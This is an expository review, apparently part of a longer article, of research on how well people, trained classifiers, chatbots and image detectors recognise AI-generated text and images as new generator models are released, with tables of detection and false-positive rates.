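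But the October 2026 version also names the five most common signs in new AI text on Wikipedia: leftover formatting symbols, AI-written edit summaries, disclaimers about which sources were available, vague claims that things are connected, and stock remarks about media coverage. The list doesn't include "delve" or dashes. The first two signs listed come from how people paste chatbot output into Wikipedia, so they may not help elsewhere. Editors based the list on what they noticed in many articles, not on a count of how often each sign occurs.

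### Whether experience keeps up with new models

Readers in general still do poorly in recent experiments. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of many experiments, describes one where eight spine surgeons and trainees couldn't tell AI-written personal statements from human ones. In another, 63 German lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts, a d′ of about 0.5. Nobody seems to have repeated Russell's experiment with the models of late 2026.

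*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the leading language models now recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors. The models can also explain their answers, and their explanations match features of AI text that earlier research had identified. Current AI writing therefore still has signs that people could in principle learn, although they may not notice every sign that a model can.

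The public seems to learn these signs from experience too slowly. "Delve" became widely known as a sign 16 months after ChatGPT's release, and authors began to drop it almost immediately. It took that long even though people had an unusually good chance to learn, since, as Yakura and colleagues point out, millions of them used the same model, GPT-3.5, for about 18 months. People now use many models with different writing styles, so a single word is less likely to identify text from all of them.

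Frequent users have done better, mainly because what they knew also applied to new models. Four of Russell's five experts recognised o1-Pro's writing though they had never used a model like it. They knew many signs, which rarely disappear all at once from a new model's writing. Nobody has tested the same readers on successive releases, so this doesn't show that they would still recognise new models' writing after several years.

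Seeing more AI text may also help people recognize it only if they know that AI wrote it. People who write with a chatbot know which sentences it produced, but most readers never find out. Expert 3 read 30 articles by o1-Pro without learning that they were AI-generated, and then caught none of the 30 disguised AI articles in the next test.

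## Text detectors tested on later language models

Detectors are easier to test on successive model releases than human readers are. Researchers can train a detector, set its false positive rate and run it on text from models released later. In the most detailed of these tests, detectors got only slightly worse over several releases and then failed almost completely on a later one. The declines were smaller in other tests, and in one of them text from newer models was easier to detect than text from older ones.

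### How detectors score a text

A trained classifier usually starts as a general language model. Nakajima and Mizuno further trained RoBERTa-base, a small model with 125 million parameters, on scientific abstracts and AI rewrites of them until it scored the rewrites higher. They also built a simpler detector that scores each sentence only by which words it contains. If a is the share of AI sentences that contain a given word and h is the share of human sentences that do, the word adds ln(a/h) to a sentence's score when it is present and ln[(1 − a)/(1 − h)] when it is absent.

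Suppose a word appears in 6% of AI sentences and 2% of human ones. The word's presence adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to a sentence's AI score, and its absence subtracts about 0.04. If the next model uses the word in only 2% of its sentences, its text will score like human text on that word. The detector can still work as long as enough other words differ in frequency between AI and human text in the same direction as before.

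Probability-based detectors, such as the zero-shot ones mentioned earlier, often summarise a language model's word probabilities as perplexity,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pₜ]

where N is the number of words and pₜ the probability of word t, given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, suggest that generated text is smoother in this respect because a generator's settings exclude very unlikely words, while human writing has irregular surprises. Binoculars compares the perplexities that two models give the same text. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words actually used are more probable than the alternatives the model would have offered at the same points.

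Some detectors worked badly from the start, rather than getting worse as new language models came out. OpenAI released a public classifier for AI text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because its accuracy was low.

### Four ways to maintain a detector

Nakajima and Mizuno's main test used 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite each abstract: 14 from OpenAI, five from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Meta. Each model first reduced an abstract to bullet points and then expanded these into a new abstract. The archive had already converted curly quotation marks, long dashes and similar characters to plain ones in the human abstracts. The researchers did the same in every text, because a detector could otherwise have used the difference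 to tell human and AI abstracts apart. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts that weren't in its training data.

They first tried four public detectors without further training: OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text, a trained classifier called RADAR, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The best result for any model version was 30.3%, by Binoculars on Llama 4 Maverick. Fast-DetectGPT caught only 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest version in the test, so its detection rate could hardly fall with later versions. Rewrites of human text are hard for such detectors to catch, as Perrone and Romano's experiment had already suggested.

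Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own detectors on different sets of rewrites, to imitate four ways of maintaining one.

| AI text used for training | Situation it imitates | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| The version under test | Full access to the model | Median 99.9% |
| That version and the company's earlier ones | Retraining as soon as a model comes out | Median 99.3% |
| Only the company's earlier versions | A new model's text arrives before anyone has collected examples | Over 85% for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5; 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
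| Only the company's earliest version in the test | A frozen detector | At most 0.6% for each version from GPT-5 on; 86% for Qwen3.8 |

Detectors trained on a model's predecessors still worked on most new releases. Across the 18 versions that they handled well, the median detection rate was 95.4%. The rate stayed high even after some big technical changes. Detectors caught 94.7% of the rewrites by Qwen3, which had a new architecture, and 99.2% of those by Llama 4 Maverick, the first Meta model in the test to route each word through only part of its network. But they caught only 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model.

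The time between releases explains this pattern poorly. GPT-5 came out only four months after GPT-4.1, the version before it. Qwen3.8 came out 23 months after the Qwen2.5 version used to train its frozen detector, which still caught 86% of its rewrites. GPT-5 came out 26 months after the GPT-4 version in the test, and the frozen detector trained on GPT-4 caught practically none of its rewrites. Retraining every two years would have been unnecessarily frequent for Qwen models and far too infrequent for GPT models.

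The detector recovered as quickly as it had failed. After GPT-5's rewrites were added to its training set, it caught 85.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5.1, the next version. The added GPT-5 rewrites, about 450 abstracts, made up only about a seventh of the AI examples in the training set.

The two failures don't depend on the type of detector or on the strict threshold. The simple word-based detector, trained on earlier versions, caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. At a 5% false positive rate, the main detector caught only 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

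Abstracts by Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5 still had plenty of traces of AI writing, but not the ones that detectors had learned from older models. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4% of them while flagging 1% of human abstracts. The bound on detection discussed earlier implies that the total variation distance between these rewrites and human abstracts is at least 0.96.

This generous estimate applies only to abstracts that a model has thoroughly rewritten. Light editing weakens detection even when the model hasn't changed. In a smaller test with about 500 abstracts, the researchers asked the models to improve the clarity and coherence of each text. Even detectors trained on the right model version had a median detection rate of 75.9%, compared with 97.3% for the original procedure at the same scale.

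### How vocabulary predicts the failures

Two human raters read GPT-5's and Llama 4 Maverick's rewrites of the same 40 abstracts and noted recurring changes. Maverick used "we" less often than the original author in 28 abstracts, while GPT-5 did so in only 7. GPT-5 added em dashes in 13, and Maverick didn't add any. A detector trained to recognize one model's habits would find few of them in the other's text.

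The Jensen–Shannon divergence adds up such differences over the whole vocabulary. Detection falls as this divergence grows (a rank correlation of −0.85). Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5 were the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of any predecessor from the same company, and also the two that detectors trained on those predecessors missed most often.

The correlation was still −0.79 after Nakajima and Mizuno allowed for the time between releases. Time could otherwise have explained it, since models released years apart may differ in both the words they use and the traces they leave. The correlation was stronger between versions from one company (−0.92) than between versions from different companies (−0.74).

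A detector trained on one company's model can work on another company's model if the two came out at about the same time. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, which came out within weeks of it. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company.

Detectors trained on new models also fail on old ones. Those trained on the three variants of GPT-5.6, released in June 2026, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the older version caught less than half of the newer version's text in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the newer version caught less than half of the older version's text in 41. Detection usually worked or failed in both directions. This is better evidence that new models replace old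 traces with different ones, because if new models simply wrote more like humans, a detector that caught their text should easily have caught the older text too. Failures on old models also matter in practice because papers written with those models remain in circulation.

A company or journal could calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's rewrites, without knowing how the model works. That makes it a promising warning sign, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts failures for releases outside this set. The correlation was also weaker with two simpler rewriting instructions, at −0.66 and −0.73. It doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, because the gap in vocabulary may just accompany changes in sentence structure or tone that matter more.

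### Covering every version at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every model available. Nakajima and Mizuno tried this in two ways, with rewrites from all 23 versions.

One approach was to run 23 detectors, each trained on a single model version, and flag an abstract if any of them did. This missed only 1.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and fewer from every other version. But it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, which would mean accusing about one honest author in eight. The rate is this high because each detector adds its own false alarms. If each had a 1% false alarm rate and their mistakes were unrelated, they would together flag 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%, of human abstracts. The real figure is lower because their false alarms partly overlap.

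The other way was to train one pooled detector on a mixture of all the rewrites. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, and the median share of rewrites it missed across versions was 2.8%. But it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it had trained on some of them.

This comparison exaggerates the trade-off between the two systems, because their false positive rates are very different. In a supplementary test, Nakajima and Mizuno applied a common threshold to the 23 detectors. They converted each detector's score into a percentile among human abstracts, took the highest percentile for each abstract, and flagged only the abstracts above a stricter limit. The false positive rate fell to 1.1%, nearly the same as the pooled detector's. The combined system then caught more AI text than the pooled detector, but it still missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

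It is unclear why the pooled detector did so badly on a model it had trained on. Muse-Glimmer supplied only about 140 of its 3,164 AI examples, so they may have had too little influence on the training. But when the researchers trained on all the available rewrites, the detector missed 37.9% on average, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how they had split the data. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites also stayed unusually close to the originals, tying with Qwen2.5's for the highest average similarity in meaning. The pooled detector missed Qwen2.5's rewrites second most often, at 8.8%. A model that changes less of an author's text should leave less to detect, but two models are too few to establish a link.

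The detector that caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites had trained only on Meta's three earlier models, the last of them 16 months older than Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained on the 22 earlier versions from all three companies caught 42.5%, which is still poor. The improvement evidently came from traces that Muse-Glimmer shared with other companies' recent models. Adding other companies' models made almost no difference for GPT-5. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions caught 26.7% of its rewrites, compared with 26.6% for one trained on OpenAI's versions alone, presumably because no company in the test had yet released a model that wrote like GPT-5.

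### A commercial detector

Most institutions buy a detector rather than build one. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram, a product that at least one leading conference has used when rejecting papers. In September 2026, they sent it 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each of the 23 versions, and counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human-written.

Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate was lowest for GPT-5, at 6.5%, even though detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models had failed to catch GPT-5's text. It was highest for Muse-Glimmer, at 79.8%. The company doesn't disclose what each version of its product was trained on, but GPT-5 had been out for over a year and Muse-Glimmer for only a month, so Pangram may well have been trained on text from GPT-5 but not from Muse-Glimmer.

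That can't be the whole explanation, because miss rates across the 23 versions showed no significant link with release date (a rank correlation of 0.25). With so few versions, only a correlation of about 0.4 or higher would be significant, so the test could have missed a modest trend. But it should have revealed a steady decline in detection large enough to explain miss rates ranging from 6.5% to 79.8%.

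The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The health sciences figure is based on only 40 papers, each rewritten 23 times. If it is accurate, undisclosed AI use is more likely to go undetected in some fields than in others, although very few honest authors are falsely flagged.

Pangram's strict threshold means it inevitably misses some AI-generated text, and it probably performs worst on rewritten abstracts. In the experiment by Anand and colleagues, it flagged 98.5% of the passages that chatbots had written themselves. The company retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, shortly after the experiment, so the exact rates are out of date.

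Nakajima and Mizuno tested short, polished English texts from a single journal. The models rewrote them by a fixed procedure, whereas real authors may exchange many messages with a chatbot. Apart from Pangram's, nearly all the results come from detectors of one design. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's models because of the company's terms of use and didn't include Google's. Tests on other kinds of text can show whether the same breaks appear elsewhere.

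### The same break in student essays

The best independent support comes from school-style essays. For *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) had seven OpenAI models each write 400 essays on two public questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Each model had its own detector, which used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the whole essay and of its individual sentences. Hao then tested every detector on essays from every model.

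Each detector worked very well on its own model's essays. The detectors for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini also worked on each other's essays, with AUCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9, but did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. The detectors for those two models worked on each other's essays but did poorly on the older group's.

Hao's essays were written from scratch and the detectors used probabilities instead of particular words, yet in both experiments GPT-5 differed sharply from some earlier models. GPT-5's low score in the abstracts is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of scientific prose or of one detector design. Hao's results also suggest that o4-mini already wrote in the new way before GPT-5 appeared, so a model's version number doesn't reliably show where such a change occurs.

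A detector trained on all seven models identified each one's essays very well. This result looks more hopeful than the pooled detector's result on abstracts, but the essay test was less demanding. Hao reports AUC and tested on only 100 human essays, so a 1% false positive rate would mean a single essay wrongly flagged. The detectors had also trained on essays about the same two questions as the test essays.

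### Smaller changes between versions

Developers often update a model without renaming it, and detectors seem to be less affected by those updates. Yu and colleagues built the benchmark EvoBench in 2025 to test detectors on successive versions of one model family, such as the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The WAVEDETECT experiments by Liu and colleagues include EvoBench results for the four public detectors that failed on the rewritten abstracts. Each cell gives the average AUC across versions, with the largest change between versions in brackets.

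| Detector | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 0.69 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.55) |
| RADAR | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.07) | 0.73 (0.03) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.76 (0.02) | 0.76 (0.07) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.74 (0.11) |
| Binoculars | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.08) |

Binoculars was the most accurate of the four detectors on every model family, and its AUC changed by 0.03 or less between versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's old detector was erratic, and on Gemini 1.5 Flash it did worse than guessing on average. The bracketed figures don't show the direction of change, so some of the changes may be improvements.

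Stable AUCs at this level are only mildly reassuring, because a detector can still miss most AI text at a strict threshold. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, RADAR had an AUC of 0.90 on abstracts written by Llama 4 Maverick but caught only 17% of them at such a threshold.

The EvoBench families also include none of the releases on which other detectors failed. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test too, detectors trained on earlier versions worked well on later versions of GPT-4o. Nakajima and Mizuno point out that training once on a family's earliest version, as EvoBench does for trained detectors, may be enough until a release like GPT-5 comes out.

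### Detectors that learn the dataset

A detector can do poorly on a new model because it never learned much about AI writing. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, such as the share of pronouns and the variation in sentence length. They used two public collections from 2025 detection contests, PAN CLEF and COLING, then tested the classifiers on text from three models released after both collections were complete.

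| Model | Missed by the PAN CLEF classifier | Missed by the COLING classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

A model that one classifier often missed was easy for the other, so none of these three was harder for both to detect. The COLING classifier's low miss rates are very weak evidence that it can detect new models. It flagged 74% of the human texts (2,753 of 3,720) in its own contest's test set, and a detector that flags nearly everything will also catch most text from new models. The test on new models included no human texts, so it couldn't measure false positives.

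Pudasaini and colleagues looked for the cause and found that this classifier relied most on the number of paragraphs. The AI texts it caught typically had one paragraph, while the human texts it accepted typically had 17. This difference reflects how the organisers collected and formatted the texts more than who wrote them. A user might defeat the detector with any model, old or new, by asking for more paragraphs.

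Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) looked for a more general explanation in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They trained detectors on every combination of seven models, six prompting methods and four kinds of text, then tested them with one of these changed at a time. The detectors were nearly perfect on the combination they had trained on, but often much worse on others. Using 80 features of style and grammar, they then checked whether accuracy fell when the differences between AI and human writing changed between training and testing. Shifts in features such as verb tense and pronoun use were correlated with the losses, in some cases above 0.7, but no single feature explained all the cases. Different detectors seem to depend on different cues, so how well detection carries over from one model to another probably depends partly on the detector.

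### When newer text was easier to detect

*LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) reports higher detection scores on text from newer models. The researchers built a large collection of English and Russian texts and trained two detectors to mark which passages in a mixed text came from a model. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of AI passages found with the share of marked passages that really are AI. One detector's F1 was 0.11 higher for each year newer the generator was. The other's was 0.05 higher, which could have been due to chance.

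Tolstykh and colleagues advise against attributing this to the generators being newer. The oldest generators in the test, such as the Russian model ruGPT and the first small Llama, were also small open models that supplied few of the training texts. F1 was between 0.29 and 0.50 for such models and between 0.83 and 0.90 for leading commercial models, which supplied most of the data. In effect, the detectors were trained mostly on newer text and then tested on older text. This could also explain why the detectors trained on GPT-5.6 missed GPT-4's abstracts.

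The researchers found a similar pattern when they applied the better detector, without retraining, to two older collections of texts that switch from human to machine authorship. It scored 0.58 for locating the switch in texts partly written by ChatGPT and 0.39 in those partly written by GPT-2 and similar early models. A detector of related design trained on each collection scored about 0.8 on both, so the older texts weren't inherently harder.

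Another experiment in *LLMTrace* shows that detectors can still detect text from an unfamiliar company's models. Tolstykh and colleagues removed every model by one developer from the training data of a detector for whole texts, then tested it on a model from that developer. For Llama 3.3, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell only from 93.4% to 93.2%. The largest loss was for a model by Mistral, from 85.9% to 84.6%. This doesn't contradict the sudden failures, because the training data still included other companies' models from the same period, so the experiment doesn't show that detectors can handle a new generation. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors also worked well on other companies' models from the same period.

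### Asking a language model

People can also use a chatbot as a detector by asking it whether a text is AI-generated. Hao calls this highly unreliable, which was true of older models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), Yuan, Guo and colleagues had 15 general-purpose models each write 1,000 texts, then asked every model to judge all 15,000 and another 1,000 written by humans. They grouped the models into three generations.

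| Models used as detectors | AI text missed, 2023–early 2024 models | AI text missed, 2024–25 models | AI text missed, 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Newer models are much better detectors. The oldest labeled almost all text as human, and those from 2024 and 2025 often mistook human text for AI text and AI text for human text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, had an average accuracy of 99.2%, so Hao's conclusion no longer holds for the best models.

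The newest text was also harder to detect. Models from 2024 and 2025 missed 48.1% of it, compared with 39.6% of the text from their own generation. Like frozen detectors, they were finished before the 2026 models existed, but their decline was small compared with the failures on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. A general-purpose model hasn't trained on the habits of one generator, so it may be less affected when those habits change. Its accuracy also had less room to fall, since these models wrongly flagged more than a third of the human texts.

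Results differed widely between models of the same generation, which the averages don't show. The oldest group contains only two models, and one model in the middle group, from the Qwen series, labelled nearly every text human. The human texts came from a public benchmark that was available by 2024. Newer models may have been trained on some of them, so their low rate of false flags could understate the rate on new writing.

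Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors worked best on the version they had trained on, but Yuan and colleagues found no such general advantage when a model judged its own writing. Four of the 15 models were significantly better on their own texts than on other models' texts from the same generation, and three were significantly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector, made more mistakes on its own texts than on any other model's.

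## Image and video detectors tested on later generators

Text detectors lost most of their accuracy at a few releases and little at the others. To test whether image detectors do the same, some researchers retrain a detector on all the generators released so far and test it on the next one. Others leave a detector unchanged and track its accuracy for several years. Retrained detectors usually work on the next generator unless it differs a lot from its predecessors. Unchanged detectors seem to decline more gradually, but pooling images from many generators can make sudden failures look gradual.

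### Training on the past, testing on the next release

Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*. They gathered 570,221 images from 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023, and trained a detector on one generator after another in order of release. At each step they tested it on all 14, including those it hadn't yet trained on.

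For most generators, the detector's AUC was 0.98 or higher just before it was trained on their images. Similarities between generators explain much of this. Training on images from Latent Diffusion, a research model, greatly improved results on Stable Diffusion, which is based on it, and on Midjourney, whose design is secret. But the detector labelled relatively few images from Adobe's Firefly correctly, even after training on the 13 other generators.

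The detector's results on GLIDE, an early diffusion model from OpenAI, show how much the threshold matters. The detector separated GLIDE's images from real ones perfectly (an AUC of 1) but flagged only 15% of them, because most scored below its threshold. A threshold just above the scores of real images would have caught nearly all of GLIDE's images, and it could have been set without using any of them.

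Pellegrini and colleagues made this kind of test into a standard benchmark, AI-GenBench. They sorted 36 generators by release date into nine windows of four. A detector trains on the first window and is scored on the second, then trains on both and is scored on the third, and so on. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) adopted the benchmark because detectors in real use also have to work on generators released after they were trained.

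The best of the twelve baseline detectors averaged an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 84% on the next window. That AUC is good, but if the scores for real and AI images followed normal curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 46% of AI images at a 1% false positive rate.

Performance also dropped in two windows, which the average doesn't show. The sharper drop came in the window with DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The smaller one came two windows earlier, with Latent Diffusion, GLIDE and other early diffusion models. So even detectors that had already trained on Latent Diffusion did worse on Stable Diffusion, which seems to contradict the earlier experiment. This may be because more than half of the generators in AI-GenBench's training set were GANs by then, whereas Epstein's first models were all diffusion models. It may also be because Pellegrini and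 colleagues compressed, blurred and resized their test images, while Epstein and colleagues only cropped theirs.

Detectors showed no comparable drop on the last window, although its newest generators, two FLUX models, came out 16 months after the newest one in the training set. In the survey by Högemann and colleagues, people recognised images from one of these models, FLUX.1-dev, as AI-generated only 29% of the time. A retrained detector can therefore work nearly as well on a new generator even when people usually fail to recognise its images.

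These results describe detectors that someone keeps up to date. They also can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of decline, because the windows range from a few months to more than a year.

### Frozen detectors on images from X

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on images that people had posted on the social network X. Their collection, CONVEX, relies on Community Notes, a system in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. They selected 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of real images from posts with misleading captions, matched by year. They ran three specialised detectors and three general-purpose models on these images without any retraining.

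| System | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Real images wrongly flagged, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

Detection fell while false positive rates stayed fairly level, so these systems became worse at telling generated images from real ones. They were never accurate enough to use alone, since even GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest false positive rate of the six, flagged 15% of real images as AI-generated.

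By late 2025, RINE could barely distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. If each half-year contained equal numbers of real and AI images, the reported accuracies imply that RINE wrongly flagged about 26% of the real ones in early 2023 and 31% in late 2025. Under the same assumption, its d′, a measure of how well a detector separates the two kinds of image, fell from about 1.3 to 0.2, while Gemma 3's fell from about 1.4 to 0.8.

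Chrysidis and colleagues describe a consistent decline over the three years, which could reflect a changing mix of generators rather than gradual ageing. Each half-year of posts includes images from old and new generators, and a new generator takes time to become popular. Suppose a detector catches 80% of images from familiar generators and 20% of those from a new one. If the new generator's share of AI images grows from nothing to two-thirds over two years, the overall detection rate falls gradually from 80% to 40%, even though the detector was just as bad at catching the new generator's images on the day the generator came out.

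CONVEX can't show how much of the decline arose this way, because fewer than one in ten notes on AI images names any AI model, and some of those refer to a chatbot that the volunteer had asked for an opinion. The smooth curve is still the relevant one for a platform that cares about its overall miss rate, but it doesn't show whether any single release caused the decline.

### What Community Notes leave out

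CONVEX includes an image as AI-generated only if someone became suspicious and wrote a note about it. It therefore leaves out fakes that fooled everyone and harmless AI pictures that nobody bothered to correct. It also lacks posts that disappeared before the researchers collected the data. If the unnoticed fakes are also harder for software to detect, the real detection rates are lower than those in the table. This seems most likely for the general-purpose models, which may rely on some of the same oddities that people do.

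The way images were selected could also affect the trend. If volunteers became better at spotting convincing fakes, the images from later years would be harder to detect even if generators had not improved.

The labels contain errors. Chrysidis and colleagues labelled the images using keywords from the notes and the judgement of Gemma 3, which was given the image, the post and the note. When they checked 100 of the supposed AI images by hand, they agreed with 91% of the labels, so some images counted as misses may be real or edited photographs. Gemma 3 was also one of the models tested, although in the test it was given only the image. Volunteers also cite Grok's answers as evidence, so images that Grok recognises as AI may be more likely to be given that label.

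The general-purpose models may also have trained on some of the older images, which would raise their early scores and exaggerate the fall. Although the false positive rate stayed level, the test can't rule out that detectors are making more mistakes on pictures from the newest phones, because posts with misleading captions often reuse old photographs.

### Detectors that anyone can download

*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of public detectors. They ran 23 pretrained variants of 16 detectors on 12 datasets covering 291 generators, with every threshold left at 0.5. Several of the researchers work for Scam.ai, a detection company that could benefit if free detectors look bad.

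The detectors' average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators from 2020–2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. On average, they correctly identified 87% of images from ProGAN, an early GAN, but only 21% of those from FLUX Dev and 18% of those from Firefly 4. These figures probably count only AI images, because a detector that called every picture real would still score 50% on an even mix of real and AI images.

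The years are approximate. Ren and colleagues date their snapshot to mid-2024, but the generators hardest to detect in it include Midjourney 7 and Imagen 4, which came out in 2025.

Accuracy also varied widely around the average. A few detectors remained nearly perfect on many recent generators, while others failed almost completely. One detector, SAFE, ranged from 3% accuracy on one dataset to nearly 100% on another. The best detector, Community-Forensics, averaged 75–78%, depending on which released versions are counted, and the worst averaged 37.5%.

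Training data explained more of the decline than design did. Three versions of the detector AIDE share one architecture, but their accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points on a collection with many recent generators. The version trained on ProGAN images failed almost completely, while the one trained on a broader set remained moderately accurate. Much of the average decline may therefore come from the many public detectors that were trained on a single old generator. In some cases the threshold also contributed, since AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was above 0.8 when accuracy was below 50%.

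Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, removed differences in training data by retraining 11 detectors on the same 144,000 images, with ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only generators. They then tested the detectors on other generators. On R3GAN, a much newer GAN, results ranged from ResNet-50, a plain neural network that caught 2% of fakes and accepted 95% of real images, to AIDE, which caught 99% and accepted 87%. Whether a new generator defeats detection therefore depends on the detector as well as the generator. On BlendFace, which swaps one face for another and leaves most of the picture unchanged, no detector caught more than 23% of fakes.

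A similar failure occurs between successive versions of one product. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors on artwork by Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, then tested them on 10,000 works by Stable Diffusion 3.5. The detectors mistook many of these for human art, but still flagged few human works as AI-generated. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is built around a transformer, a different type of network from the U-Net at the core of the earlier versions. Epstein's detector had an AUC of at least 0.98 on a diffusion transformer it hadn't trained on, so that change alone doesn't always cause a failure.

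### A formula for the decay

Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, offer an explicit forecast. After k further steps, they estimate, a detector's AUC will be

AUC = 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54^k

They trained small detectors on six datasets in order of release, from 2018 to 2024, using 618 combinations of training methods and settings. The 0.094 is the largest margin above guessing that any combination reached on the next dataset. To get 0.54, they divided the margin two datasets ahead by the margin one dataset ahead and averaged the results. Here k = 0 means the next dataset, so k = 3 means four datasets ahead.

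| k | 0.54^k | Predicted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.515 |

Nearly all the loss happens before the formula's starting point, although the formula seems to describe a rapid collapse. A detector at 0.594 is already close to guessing, and the three further steps lower its score by only 0.08. The more important claim is that no detector in the experiment could recognise even the next dataset.

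The decay factor is also unreliable, because it averages ratios of numbers near zero. If a detector's AUC is 0.51 on the next dataset and 0.53 on the one after, the ratio of the amounts above 0.5 is 0.03 ÷ 0.01, or 3. If the first figure is 0.49 instead, the ratio is −3. Both detectors are practically guessing, yet one raises the average and the other lowers it. The formula then multiplies this average by a best case, on the untested assumption that the same factor applies at every later step.

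The six datasets differ in subject as well as generator, and include face-swap videos, clips of faces from the internet, and pictures of everyday objects. The real material changes at each step along with the fake, so a detector may fail because it has never trained on anything like the new photographs. The last two datasets, COCOFake and CIFAKE, share a generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet no detector that had trained on COCOFake scored above 0.594 on CIFAKE. Detection failed to transfer between these two sets of images from the same generator, although Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves a unique signature that doesn't transfer to others.

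This is probably the main reason for the disagreement with AI-GenBench, where the best detector averaged 0.94 on new generators. AI-GenBench draws its real images from the same four collections in training and testing, and its next window usually contains relatives of generators in the training set. Its detectors are also larger than those of Fontana and colleagues, who chose models small enough for a phone and trained them on at most 64,000 of the nearly 5.8 million available samples. But size can't easily explain the whole gap, since even the weakest of AI-GenBench's twelve baselines averaged 0.69.

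The photographs people post also change over time, though rarely as much as they differ between these datasets. Detectors therefore probably do somewhat worse in real use than on AI-GenBench, but much better than the formula predicts. The formula also has no timescale, since a step could be a few months or more than two years.

### What release date adds

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) initially expected a generator's release date to help predict how badly detectors would do on its output, but later abandoned that expectation. The analysis covers 21 generators of fake faces from 2016 to 2024 and one main detector, Xception, trained on face swaps.

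Biswas studied calibration, which is whether a detector's scores can be read as probabilities. If a detector is well calibrated, nine in ten of the images it scores at 0.9 are fake. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of fakes. Biswas found that calibration error was higher on generators where the detector's AUC was lower, with a correlation of −0.98. On generators where the AUC was below 0.60, scores that Biswas had adjusted using familiar generators were off by 0.45 on average.

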